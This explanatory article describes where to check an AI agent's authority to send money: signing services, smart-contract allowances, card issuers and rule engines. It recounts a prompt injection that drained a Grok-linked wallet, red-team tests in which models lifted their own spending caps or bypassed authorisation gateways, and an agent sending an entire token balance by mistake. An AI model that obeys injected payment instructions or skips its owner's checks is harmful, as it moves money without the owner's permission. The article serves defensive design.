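# Checking and recording an AI agent's permission to move money

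## How an agent's withdrawal happens and where permission enters

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that chooses and starts actions on someone's behalf. Some agents now have money, which they use to buy data or computing time, trade, or tip strangers. Much early experimentation uses cryptocurrency because conventional finance requires onboarding, identity screening and an agreement on liability before anyone can transact, while a public blockchain already lets a program control an address and pay from it (Gong, 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*).

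The owner is the person or organisation whose money the agent moves. Few owners want an agent to have free use of the whole balance, so they write a policy, a set of rules that each proposed payment must satisfy, such as a cap on the amount or a list of allowed recipients. A policy check tests a proposed payment against those rules before the payment goes out and returns a result, called the verdict. Whether the check protects the owner depends mostly on where it sits between the agent's decision and the transfer, and on whether the agent can bypass it.

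### The path of 0.05 ETH

Suppose an agent manages a small balance of ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and decides to send 0.05 ETH to a supplier. The agent's owner has set two rules. Each withdrawal must be no more than 0.1 ETH and must go to a recipient on a list the owner drew up.

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. An ordinary account on it has an address and a balance. Anyone who knows the account's private key, a very large secret number, controls the account and can spend the balance. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key and uses it. The coins are entries in the ledger, so "the agent has a wallet" means that the agent can get a particular key used.

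The agent starts by requesting a transfer of 0.05 ETH to a particular address. Software then turns the request into a transaction, the structured message that Ethereum accepts. The transaction contains the destination address, the amount, a counter that numbers the account's transactions, limits on the network fee, and an identifier for the chain. The amount is given in wei, each a billionth of a billionth of an ether, so 0.05 ETH is written as 50,000,000,000,000,000. The transaction also has a field for call data, which matters a good deal for checking.

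Call data is input for a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds or moves assets according to its code. A plain payment from an ordinary account leaves this field empty. If the owner keeps the money in a contract, the withdrawal transaction goes to the contract's address with zero in the amount field. The call data then contains a code for the contract's withdrawal function, followed by the supplier's address and the amount, 0.05 ETH. Payments in tokens other than ether also follow this pattern, with the token's own contract as the destination and the real recipient's address in the call data. A check that read only the destination and amount fields would treat such a payment as a zero-value transaction to a familiar contract and approve it.

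The decision point, the component that evaluates the policy and issues the verdict, now runs the policy check. It compares 0.05 with 0.1, looks for the supplier's address on the list, and returns "allowed". Other verdicts are possible. Philips (2026), a staff engineer at the American bank Lead Bank, describes a wallet that can also require an extra approval when a payment falls outside preset limits. Its rules cover rate, time window and category of spending as well as amount and counterparty.

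The verdict goes to the enforcement point, the component that can stop the payment if the verdict is missing or negative. In this example, the enforcement point is a signing service that holds the private key and runs separately from the agent. It must check that the transaction it is asked to sign is the one that passed. It does this using an action commitment, which is a hash of every detail of the proposed action. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data of any size. On Ethereum it is 32 bytes long, and changing one digit of the payment amount produces a completely different hash.

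The service also uses a hash to sign the transaction. It combines the transaction's hash with the private key to produce a signature, a pair of large numbers that it attaches to the transaction. Anyone can use the signature and the hash to confirm that the paying address's key produced the signature, but nobody can feasibly work backwards to the key. Changing the recipient or the amount afterwards would change the hash, so the signature would no longer match.

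The service then broadcasts the signed transaction by sending it to one of the network's computers, which passes it to the others. These computers check that the signature is valid, that the counter is the next in order and that the balance covers the amount and the fee. They cannot check whether the owner wanted the payment. One of them puts the transaction into a block, the ledger's unit of update. The network normally treats that block as final within about a quarter of an hour, and the payment is then settled.

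Besides the ledger entry, there should be a receipt, which is a signed record of the policy check kept for later inspection. The ledger shows that 0.05 ETH moved and between which addresses, but not which rules were in force or why the payment passed. It also doesn't show withdrawals that the check refused, because they never reach the chain. Philips therefore wants the wallet to record what the agent requested, what the wallet approved or denied, what settled, and the policy behind each decision.

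### Why the check comes before the signature

Anyone who has a copy of a signed transaction can submit it to the network without a password or further consent. A stranger who finds one in a log file cannot redirect the money, but can make the payment go through after the owner has decided against it. On Ethereum, an ordinary signed transaction has no expiry date and stays usable until the account uses the same counter number (nonce) for another transaction.

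If the agent signs a transaction before a checker decides whether to broadcast it, the check can be bypassed. The checker can decline to send the transaction, but it cannot stop anyone else from sending it, including the agent if it has kept a copy and has a network connection.

The owner has only poor options once a withdrawal has been broadcast. In the short time before it is included in a block, the owner can try to replace it by sending a different transaction with the same counter number and a higher fee, but the original may still be included first. Once the block is final, nobody at Ethereum has the job of reversing the payment. Some token issuers can freeze balances, and the recipient can send the money back, but that is a new payment and depends on the recipient's goodwill or fear.

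The check normally has to come before the signature, but money inside a smart contract is an exception because the contract can enforce the rules itself. The agent signs a transaction asking for a withdrawal, and the contract then tests the request or looks for a valid verdict. If the request fails, nothing is spent except the fee. The owner is still safe because the signature alone does not release the money. In general, the check must come before the last step at which the withdrawal can still be stopped, which for an ordinary account is signing.

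So the agent must not hold the key to such an account. An agent that can read the private key can sign whatever it likes and skip the policy check, either by mistake or because someone talked it into doing so. Philips also requires the wallet to keep signing keys out of the agent's process, and notes that in practice, teams in a hurry give agents a company card or a reusable access key. These credentials get copied into scripts and other environments until nobody can say how far the agent's spending power extends.

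### Identity, permission, conduct and reputation

People discussing "trust" in agents tend to combine questions that have separate answers. Gong lists identity, authorisation, payment, execution, verification and reputation as distinct functions. For a single withdrawal, four questions are enough.

A login, a key or an entry in a public registry of agents can establish which software sent the request and who is responsible for it. The policy defines what the agent may do in general, and the verdict determines whether it may make this payment. The ledger, which records the transfer, and the logs of the services involved show what the agent did. The agent's reputation is what others report about its past conduct, which a supplier might read before agreeing to deal with it.

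Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The agent in the example might prove beyond doubt that it is the owner's agent and still ask for 5 ETH, fifty times the 0.1 ETH cap. It might have paid a thousand suppliers on time and now be acting on a forged invoice. An accurate ledger entry shows that money moved, whether the transfer was authorized or a theft. Only the second question concerns permission, and it is the only one of the four that must be answered before the transaction is signed.

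The mix-up that costs money is to treat identity as permission: the request came from the right account, so the payment goes out.

### Two payments that a simple rule would have refused

In May 2026 an attacker took three billion DRB tokens, worth about $150,000, from a wallet belonging to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankrbot, an agent that carries out crypto transactions on request, made the transfer. The attacker used prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that it wrongly treats as an instruction. Bankr, the service behind the bot, said the injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr", according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Estimates of the tokens' value vary with the price used. The same article gives a figure near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI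 Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr's explanation of the wallet treats identity as permission. The wallet was tied to Grok's X account, so, in Bankr's words, "whoever controls that account controls the wallet." The instruction did come from Grok's account, so there was no error about who was asking.

Bankr says that about 80% of the money was returned, though not through any feature of the payment system. According to a group representing the token's holders, the attacker offered to return it only after the community had obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported on the incident. Bankr's founder said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this sort of chain, but that the safeguard was lost in a rewrite. Bankr has since restored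 a stricter block and added optional controls, including restrictions on network addresses and a switch that turns off actions triggered by replies on X. These measures limit how an instruction can reach the bot, but they do not check the resulting payment.

The other loss involved no attacker, if its operator is right. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (February 2026), pashpashpash describes giving an agent named Lobstar Wilde a social media account and a wallet holding $50,000. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave it five percent of the supply. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged in its replies. Then its session crashed, and the operator had to start a new one. The agent relearned the habit by rereading its old conversations, but did not learn that it already owned some 52 million tokens.

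A stranger told the agent a story about a sick uncle and asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $320. The agent bought roughly that much of its token, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the entire balance of 52 million tokens for what it had just bought, and sent them all. The operator puts their value at roughly $450,000, while the news site SolanaFloor reports $441,000 and about 53 million tokens. Both are paper values, since selling 5% of the supply of a days-old token at once would probably have brought in much less. By luck, trading fees from the publicity lifted the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the day, according to the operator.

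A cap on the amount would have refused both payments. Lobstar Wilde's gifts ran to a few hundred dollars, and later that day it paid people $500 each for completing tasks. A limit of $500 per payment would have let all of that through and stopped a transfer 900 times as large. The limit could even have been a number of tokens, which avoids having to look up a price: at the operator's valuation, $320 came to about 37,000 tokens, against the 52 million that left. (A token limit goes stale when the price moves, so somebody has to maintain it.)

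A list of allowed recipients would suit the Bankrbot case better than the Lobstar Wilde case. It would have stopped the Bankrbot transfer, assuming nobody had added the attacker's address to it. It would also have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but it would have blocked every other gift to a stranger too, and making those gifts was the agent's main activity. For the Grok wallet, the list is arguably a better rule than a cap on each transfer, because an attacker could get around a $1,000 cap by asking for the money in 150 instalments, unless a second rule limited the total.

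Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) take much the same view of both incidents in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. They test a rule that every payment must go to an approved merchant and stay under a per-payment cap, and they point out that the result depends on the payment, not on how the agent was persuaded. Applying the rule to Lobstar Wilde therefore doesn't require working out what the agent intended. Their system checks a recorded trace after the payment and compensates the user from a deposit made by the agent's provider, so it would not have prevented either loss. Applying the same rule at the signing step would have prevented both. At either stage, the rule needs the recipient and the amount as structured data. When Hua and colleagues ran a recipient rule over test sessions, it flagged a harmless email to a user's wife because her address appeared only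 in the user's written instructions and not on the list of approved recipients.

It is less clear how often a capable agent now needs this protection. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), which presents a system that tests transactions before they are signed, reports a small experiment in which two Claude models each operated a wallet for ten tasks. Six of the ten tasks included a planted injection. The models resisted most of the injections. Both ignored a spoofed invoice, for example, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a bridge moves assets between blockchains) that the experimenters had planted in the documentation. The system under test blocked that deposit, and so did a plain list of allowed destinations. In a scripted version of the same attack, two variants of a check that asked a language model to judge the transaction let it through.

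Twenty episodes are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. The experimenters had also told the agents that the chain was a test network, which may have affected how careful they were. The weaker model, according to its own output, also tried to follow two more injections, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked those attempts before any transaction reached the wallet's checks.

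## Choosing who makes the check

The safety filter and the pre-signing check in the Claude experiment ran in two different places, and an owner can choose from others too. The check can run in the agent's own software, in an outside service that returns verdicts, in the wallet provider's signing service, in the smart contract that holds the funds, or at the bank or card issuer. The owner's rule from the earlier example, which allows at most 0.1 ETH and only to a listed recipient, protects the money very differently in each place.

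Computer security has a test for this choice. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the *reference monitor*, a component that stands between programs and the resources they try to use. It must check every attempt to use those resources. Anyone whose actions it restrains must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise the owner can only assume that it meets the first two requirements.

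For a payment, this means that every route to a signature goes through the policy check, the agent cannot edit the policy, and somebody has read the code that evaluates it. The tampering requirement is stricter than it sounds, because an attacker who has persuaded the agent to cooperate can do whatever the agent can do.

| Where the check runs | What it has to go on | Who can bypass or alter it | When it is offline | Whom the owner must trust |
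|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | The conversation, the owner's request, the proposed payment | Anyone who controls the agent's machine, often including the agent | Depends on whether the software stops or carries on without it | Whoever wrote and runs that software |
| Outside verdict service | Whatever the caller sends | The agent, unless the signer demands a verdict; the service's staff | Payments stop, or go out unchecked | The service, and whoever runs the enforcement point |
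| Wallet provider's signing service | The exact transaction and the wallet's history | The provider's staff; anyone who takes over the owner's login | Nothing moves | The provider |
| Smart contract | The request, its own records, other data on the chain | Whoever holds the keys that change its settings; anyone who finds a bug | It runs whenever the chain runs | The code and the holders of those keys |
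| Bank or card issuer | Merchant, amount, account history | The bank's staff; the agent, if it has another way to pay | The card network may answer in the bank's place | The bank and its dispute process |

### The agent's own software

The simplest measure is to tell the agent in its instructions never to send more than 0.1 ETH. This hardly counts as a check, because other text the model reads can outweigh that instruction, including text from the person who wants the money. In tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed the user's policies to lift their own spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

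Ordinary code is a better choice for making the check. Many agent frameworks (the software that runs a model and gives it tools) offer a hook, which is code that runs whenever the model makes a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function, such as a transfer. The hook can refuse a transfer if the amount is above 0.1. It can also use information that later checks rarely have, such as the owner's original request, the invoice and the conversation that led to the payment.

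But the hook usually runs on the same machine as the agent and with the same privileges. An agent that can edit files may therefore be able to tamper with the hook's settings, and an agent with a command line may be able to transfer money without calling the hooked function, which would bypass the check.

A check here is still worth having against mistakes such as Lobstar Wilde's, where the agent was not trying to bypass any controls. It would do much less against someone the agent was helping.

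### A verdict service that the agent may ignore

Moving the policy to another machine, where the agent has no credentials, stops the agent from tampering with it. Whether the check always runs then depends on who has to call it.

Suppose the agent's instructions tell it to consult the verdict service before every payment. It asks about paying the supplier 0.05 ETH, receives "allowed", and requests a signature. The next day, the agent reads a planted text that convinces it that a payment of 5 ETH is urgent and already approved. It skips the verdict service and goes straight to the signing service, which signs. The rules were sound, but the second payment was never checked against them. The verdict service's log shows no sign of a problem because it contains only the first request, which was properly approved.

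A service of this kind is advisory, and it fails the requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built an authorisation gateway on a separate host and connected it to two agent runtimes that still had their built-in tools for shell commands, files and web access. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. A model can bypass a gateway without any bad intention if a more readily available tool does the job.

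He proposes three remedies of increasing strength. A script can inspect the agent's configuration and raise an error if overlapping tools are still switched on. The network can block all the agent's routes out except the gateway. Or the gateway can keep all the secrets and release them only into calls it has authorised, so an agent that bypasses it cannot pay. For a wallet, the equivalent of the third remedy is a signing service that refuses to sign without a valid verdict. The outside service is then a real decision point, because the signing service acts as its enforcement point.

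If the verdict service goes down, the signer can refuse every payment (fail closed) or sign without a verdict (fail open). Failing open gives an attacker a reason to take the service down, while failing closed can leave a supplier unpaid over a weekend. For irreversible payments, failing closed is normally better, with a separate way for the owner to pay manually.

The service also checks only what it receives, so the signer still has to compare the action commitment with the transaction it is asked to sign.

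### The Open Agent Passport and its bounty

The Open Agent Passport combines the two places covered so far. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a hook in the agent's framework that pauses each tool call while a policy engine, normally in the cloud, decides whether to allow it. The "passport" is a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits.

The engine first confirms that the passport is active and lists the requested kind of action. It then looks up the rules for that kind of action and checks that someone has verified the holder's identity thoroughly enough. This check does not score past conduct. Next, the engine goes through the rules and refuses the call as soon as it breaks one. If the call passes every check, the engine allows it, or sends it to a human if the passport requires approval.

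Uchibeke requires five properties of such a system:

- **Determinism:** the same inputs always produce the same verdict, with no AI model involved in the evaluation.
- **Completeness:** every valid input gets a verdict.
- **Fail-closed:** an invalid passport or missing policy leads to refusal.
- **Non-bypassability:** the call cannot run without an "allow".
- **Auditability:** every verdict leaves a signed log entry.

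Completeness here covers only the calls that reach the engine. Non-bypassability, which covers whether calls reach it at all, is the one property that Uchibeke cannot derive from his algorithm. It depends on the framework calling the hook, which he lists among his assumptions as "platform trust". An attacker who controls the framework can skip the hook. The design does well on being small enough to verify, since its rules are limited to comparisons and list membership and there are typically three to eight per kind of action. But it only assumes non-bypassability, the requirement that advisory services fail.

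Speed is a weak objection. Across 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than about 77. Looking up the passport took roughly 20 of the 53 milliseconds, evaluating the policy took 15 and signing the verdict took 10. The 53 milliseconds do not include the network trip between the agent and the server. Running the evaluation locally was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it required starting a Python process. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for his gateway, but that covers only a local evaluation, so the two systems' times are not comparable. Both are very short compared with the quarter of an hour an Ethereum payment takes to become final.

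The better-known result comes from a live bounty. APort Technologies, which Uchibeke founded and which runs the reference implementation, invited the public to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers and offered $5,000 to anyone who beat the hardest of five tiers. Nobody beat it in 879 attempts. The easiest tier used the same model and engine but a permissive policy (any merchant, high limits), and 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). In 202 of the 788 attempts, the model itself declined to request a transfer. The engine checked the other 586 and refused only five.

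The policy engine ran in both the easiest and hardest tiers, so the contrast is between two policies. On the easiest tier, the engine approved nearly everything because its policy allowed it. On the hardest tier, its refusals held even when the participant had persuaded the model, and Uchibeke reports several sessions in which this happened. An owner would want this property from the design, and the evidence for it is decent.

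It is less clear how strict the winning policy was. Uchibeke describes it in one place as having zero capabilities and a $0 limit, which would block every transfer regardless of who asked, and in another as permitting transfers to listed recipients within limits. The refusal counts don't show which description is right. A policy that permits nothing would be expected to refuse requests for "unknown capability", and that was the most common reason in the whole test, at 1,453. But the hardest tier alone produced 1,911 refusals, and only 150 of those were for malformed requests. If the policy did permit nothing, the zero result was close to guaranteed.

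Results for the three middle tiers would be more informative, since an owner who wants an agent to pay people needs a policy between the extremes, but Uchibeke gives no success rates for them. Subtracting the two outer tiers from his totals leaves 1,940 decisions, of which the engine allowed 1,437, though an allowed transfer was not necessarily a successful attack. He also doesn't report how many legitimate payments the strict policy would have refused.

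Uchibeke notes that participants chose their own tiers and tended to use persuasion rather than technical attacks. An owner can therefore learn little from the result of zero in 879 about attacks on the hook or the signing keys. He has promised to release the data with a later paper, but an independent test would be more useful than either the data or the paper.

### Requests from someone posing as the owner

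A rule about amounts and recipients applies the same way no matter who asked for the payment. Suppose the agent reads a chat channel where the supplier can also write, and the supplier posts a message in the owner's name asking for another 0.05 ETH. The amount is under the cap and the address is on the list, so the verdict is "allowed", and the supplier can try again the next day.

Kodathala's gateway authenticates each message from a user. The user's software uses their secret key to compute a code from their identity, the session, a hash of the message, a number that works only once and the time, and attaches the code to the message. The gateway rejects a message if its code is wrong, its number has been used before or it is more than five minutes old. Every tool call must name the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the policy for the person who sent that message. The supplier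 cannot pass as the owner by writing "this is the owner" in the channel, because producing the owner's code requires the owner's secret key.

To test what checking the sender adds, Kodathala took nine cases from a published study in which researchers spent two weeks attacking live agents. His full design blocked all nine. A version with rules on actions alone, modelled on the Open Agent Passport, blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner also needed, so the rules had to permit it for both or forbid it for both. Kodathala wrote the reduced version himself rather than running the Passport's own code, so the result shows the value of checking the sender but does not rank the products. Few of the nine cases concern payments. A tight list of recipients would limit what an impostor could gain from a wallet, though the impostor could still pay the supplier in the example.

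Checking the sender doesn't stop a harmful request that carries the right authority, as happened with Grok's wallet. Kodathala acknowledges the same weakness in his own gateway, where an injection that takes effect while the owner is the active user is checked only against the rules on amounts, recipients and frequency.

### The wallet provider's signing service

A provider that holds the key, or part of it, can run the check on the exact transaction it is about to sign. The agent has no other way to get a signature, so the check always runs. But the provider's engine may be large and private, and the owner can usually verify it only by trying payments that should fail.

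Cobo, which provides wallets for digital assets, documents a three-stage check before signing. Its engine first checks whether the agent's "pact", its grant of authority, covers the kind of operation requested. The engine immediately refuses a transfer under a pact for contract calls, for example. It then applies rules on matters such as the token, destination and value, starting with the rules for all the owner's wallets, then those for the individual wallet, then those in the pact. Finally, it checks whether the payment would take the agent's total over a limit for the past hour, day, week or 30 days.

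The outcome can be "allow", "deny" or "require approval". If approval is required, Cobo holds the operation and notifies the owner. A refusal for overspending includes the amount the agent has spent, the limit and when the window resets. These details help an honest agent plan, but they would also help a hijacked agent time its spending.

Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, took longer to offer exact limits. When it launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026, it let owners confine an agent to a separate portfolio and promised precise rules "soon". Agent Controls followed on 11 November, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Owners can now cap the size of each trade and the volume traded in 24 hours, and can set a percentage loss at which the agent must stop trading until they switch it back on. A fourth control, which will restrict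 the kinds of product an agent may trade, has yet to launch.

The Paypers reports that these limits run on Coinbase's servers and that owners change them through their own login, which has a password and a second factor. The agent therefore cannot edit its permissions. However, the controls cover trades, which change what the owner holds without sending money to anyone else. For agents that buy data and services over x402, a protocol for attaching payments to web requests, Coinbase's documentation gives a separate cap of 5 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar) per payment.

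Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of websites, has announced something similar but has not shipped it. Papper, in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, describes virtual wallets for agents with an allowance, a list of approved payees and a maximum transaction size, plus a human who can override a refusal. Fortune (2026) covered the plan in early August. According to documentation Cloudflare (2026) updated on 19 August, customers could reserve a name for a future wallet but could not yet use it to send, receive or hold funds. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) objects that the controls limit single payments and not sequences. That seems slightly harsh, since an allowance limits the total, but no control in the announcement would catch a series of small approved purchases that make no sense together.

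All of these designs require the owner to trust the provider not to take the money, lose the key or misapply the rules. Splitting the key reduces some of this need for trust. Circle, which issues USDC, offers agent wallets in which each signature requires two shares of a key, neither of which reaches the agent. Circle says it cannot move funds without the owner's authorisation. It can still refuse to move them, and it screens every transfer against sanctions controls before submission. If either share became permanently unavailable, nobody could move the money unless a recovery method had already been arranged.

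The settings page is the weak spot in this group. Coinbase relies on the owner's login, and Circle emails the owner a code to confirm each rule about recipients. Those protections depend on the agent not acting as the owner elsewhere. But many people want an agent that can read their email and use their browser, and such an agent may be able to collect the code or use a browser that is already logged in. Whoever sets up the wallet should keep the approval channel out of the agent's reach, for example on a separate phone.

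### The contract that holds the funds

A smart account is a wallet built as a smart contract, with rules about whose signatures can release its money. Safe, one of the most widely used, has an optional allowance module. This is a second contract that the account's owners authorize to pay out money without their usual signatures, up to limits they record on the blockchain.

The owners enter the agent's address, a token, an amount and, optionally, a period after which the allowance refills. Say they allow 0.1 ETH a day. The agent calls the module and requests 0.05 ETH for the supplier. The module adds that to what the agent has already spent that day, checks that the total is within the allowance, and instructs the account to pay. A second request for 0.05 ETH also passes. A third fails if the agent makes it before the allowance refills.

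In this arrangement the agent can hold its own key, because that key can spend only the allowance. A thief who copied it could take whatever remained of the day's 0.1 ETH, then another 0.1 ETH each day until the owners noticed and removed the permission.

An allowance module probably comes closest to Anderson's requirements. The network's computers run its code on every request, the agent cannot change that code, and the program is short enough for an outsider to read. It also doesn't depend on a company's server staying up. But the account carries out the module's instructions, so a bug in the module could expose the whole balance. Anyone with enough of the owners' keys can also change or bypass the limits.

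The contract also has no access to the invoice, the agent's reasons or the dollar price of ether unless somebody supplies that data on the chain. Safe's module limits how much of a token the agent can spend but has no list of recipients, so in the example it would enforce the owner's spending limit but not the supplier list. Other contracts grant finer delegated permissions, which give the owner more to inspect before signing.

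### The bank or card issuer

If the agent pays by card, the issuing bank can decline the payment even when the agent's software has approved it. The bank has long experience of fraud and typically knows the merchant, the amount and the cardholder's history. It does not usually have the owner's instructions to the agent, so it cannot tell when the agent buys the wrong goods from a respectable shop.

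OpenAI's wallet for ChatGPT requires the owner to approve a payment before the bank checks it. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the owner reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the merchant nor the agent gets the real details. Banks and networks still evaluate the transaction, sometimes too strictly, because their systems may mistake a legitimate agent for a fraudster. The owner also keeps the card's usual protection in eligible disputes. If the check is made at one of the other places in the table, a payment allowed by mistake may well be final.

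A prepaid account offers cruder protection by capping an agent's spending at the amount its owner has loaded, even if every other rule fails. Cashfree, an Indian payments company with a central bank licence to issue prepaid instruments, launched a wallet for agents in November 2026. *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (Kawale, 2026) reports that owners load money and set a budget and rules, and that the agent can so far only pay bills. The agent never gets the owner's bank details.

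When a bank's systems are down, the card network may approve or decline payments on its behalf using simpler rules, so a limit held only at the bank may not always apply. A wallet that carries a card company's name may also lack an issuer's check. Visa's experimental agent wallet uses a card to verify the agent, but the agent pays in a dollar-pegged token from the owner's wallet, according to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*. The protection comes from the wallet, which by default requires the owner's approval before each payment and does not let the agent raise its own limit.

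### Fixed rules or a model as judge

The decision point in any of these places could be a set of fixed rules or a second AI model that judges each payment, except in the contract, where running a large model is impractical.

The advantage of fixed rules is that no argument can change their verdict. The number 5 is larger than 0.1 whatever the reason for the payment. The same payment under the same policy and running totals always gets the same verdict, so someone can recompute it a year later. A person can also work through every possible outcome of eight comparisons, which nobody can do for a language model.

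A model is most useful for checking payments that the author of the rules did not foresee. For example, a forged invoice for 0.09 ETH would satisfy both of the owner's rules if it named a listed supplier whose receiving account the forger now controls. A model with access to the order history might detect that the owner never ordered the goods or has already paid the supplier for them. A model can also apply an instruction such as "only things we need for the March project", which fixed rules could express only if somebody first labelled every purchase.

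Model judges have done poorly in tests so far, though not all of the tests were a fair measure of them. Two judges missed the fake bridge in *Proof-Gated Signing*. Kodathala ran a content-safety classifier on eight attacks and it flagged four, but such classifiers look for harmful text, and an unauthorised payment reads like any other request. His tests of 15 models acting as agents may be a better guide to what a judge could do. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and a model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call even once in five runs. The one model that refused everything might make a good judge, but eight scenarios are few, and an attacker who fails with one wording can try another.

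The Tom's Guide article *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes OpenAI's finding that a model can rely on its own judgement about likely harm instead of the account holder's permission. A judge built on a similar model could make the same mistake and approve a payment because it seems harmless, even though the account holder never permitted it.

The sensible way to combine fixed rules with a model is to run the rules first and have the model check only the payments that pass. The model can refuse a payment or send it to the owner, but it cannot approve one that the rules refused. If an attacker fools the model, the owner still has the full protection of the rules. The model's check adds some delay, which Uchibeke puts at 50 to 200 milliseconds per call, and holds up some good payments by mistake.

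Fixed rules also hold up legitimate payments. Kodathala tested a list of known payees on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The list blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked an honest first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when not under attack fell from 100% to 80%. No attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway, so the list did more harm than good in that test, as Kodathala acknowledges for one of the two models. A rule that sent first-time payees to the owner for approval would have let the honest payment through after a short wait. Cobo's engine can refer payments for approval in this way. The Open Agent Passport specification includes this option, but the reference implementation that Uchibeke describes did not yet support it.

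## Writing the rules and evaluating a withdrawal

Asking the owner to approve first-time payees makes sense if the owner sets the rules, as is usual. But a withdrawal may also have to satisfy a grant the owner signed months earlier, or the rules of a company the owner has never dealt with.

### Where the rules get their authority

The owner sets most limits on an agent's wallet. Under *ERC-8196*, a draft Ethereum standard for agents' wallets, the wallet carries out a transaction only if it comes with cryptographic proof that it complies with the asset owner's policy. If the owner enters a cap of 0.1 ETH and a list of suppliers, both apply to every withdrawal until the owner changes them.

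A mandate is a specific permission that the owner signs in advance. It might let the agent pay one supplier up to 0.3 ETH in total before the end of the month. The supplier can check the signature without access to the owner's settings. According to *Agent Authorization*, part of the documentation for Google's AP2 payment protocol, the supplier must also trust whoever vouches for the signer, which can be the agent's provider. To change the terms, the owner signs a new mandate.

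Rules can also come from a third party, as they do with a corporate expense card. An employee who pays for a hotel with the company's card has no signed permission for that hotel. The card network applies its fraud rules to every payment and can change them without asking anyone to sign again. Neither the employee nor the hotel can read those rules, because thieves could use published rules to avoid detection. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), another draft Ethereum standard, argues that agents in regulated businesses are in the same position as the employee. An operator screens their payments under rules that may change weekly.

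ERC-8354 lets the operator keep such rules secret and still show that it applied them. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a computation followed its program without revealing its private inputs. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy leaves a refused agent unable to tell a harsh rule from a mistake. They suggest that operators disclose the rules privately to auditors, who can check them against a fingerprint on record, and they would treat an operator that discloses its rules to nobody as unaccountable.

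A single withdrawal may fall under all three kinds of authority. Fatonie and colleagues distinguish permission, which a verdict grants, from capacity, which a mandate grants, and require both. An agent with permission to pay the supplier still can't do so if it has already spent the mandate's 0.3 ETH. Their standard leaves tracking the amount spent to a separate proposal, ERC-8312. As of early August 2026, their working implementation could prove only that an item was on an allowed list, so an owner who wants a daily cap needs something else to enforce it.

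The builder also has to decide how policies combine. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for keeping agents' payments within limits their owners set, approves a payment if any active policy permits it. This works well for separate grants, such as "up to 100 USDC to this vendor". But if the owner forgot to delete an emergency policy allowing 5 ETH to anyone, the 0.1 ETH cap gives little protection. Cobo's engine, by contrast, stops at the first denial. A sensible compromise is to let any grant permit a payment but require every payment to stay within the owner's overall limits.

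### The usual rules

| Rule | Example | What it limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | 0.1 ETH | The size of one mistake | Many small payments |
| Cap per period | 100 USDC a day | The total loss in that period | Bad payments below the cap |
| Allowed recipients | Six named suppliers | Where money can go | A false invoice from a listed supplier |
| Allowed contracts and methods | Only the withdrawal function of one contract | Which programs the agent can use, and how | A harmful amount in an allowed call |
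| Rate limit | Ten payments an hour | Loops and bursts | One large payment |
| Approval above a threshold | The owner confirms anything over 500 USDC | Large payments that nobody has looked at | A large payment split into small ones |

Wang's engine doesn't limit the number of payments, but it adds rules for operating hours, permitted blockchains and the minimum balance a payment must leave behind. It can also send a first payment to the owner for review, but it checks only whether the agent has ever made a successful payment under the same policy. After one payment succeeds, later payments under that policy don't trigger this review, even if they go to new recipients. Catching new recipients requires a separate record for each one.

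Another problem with Wang's list of recipients is that the engine skips the check when the list is empty. An owner who deletes the last supplier to stop all payments therefore allows payments to anyone, although AESP does require the owner's fingerprint or face scan for that change. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) does the opposite and denies any action for which no policy exists. AADP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the internet protocol standards body, and it has no official standing. Denial is the better default for money, so an empty list should block all payments.

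PolicyLayer's *Architecture Overview*, which documents a commercial policy service, puts the checks in this order: recipient list, number of payments, cap per payment, hourly cap and daily cap. Checks that only compare values can run in any order and give the same yes or no, although the reported reason may differ. A check that reserves money from a budget should come last. Otherwise, a payment that fails a later rule leaves its amount reserved.

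### What the check has to decode

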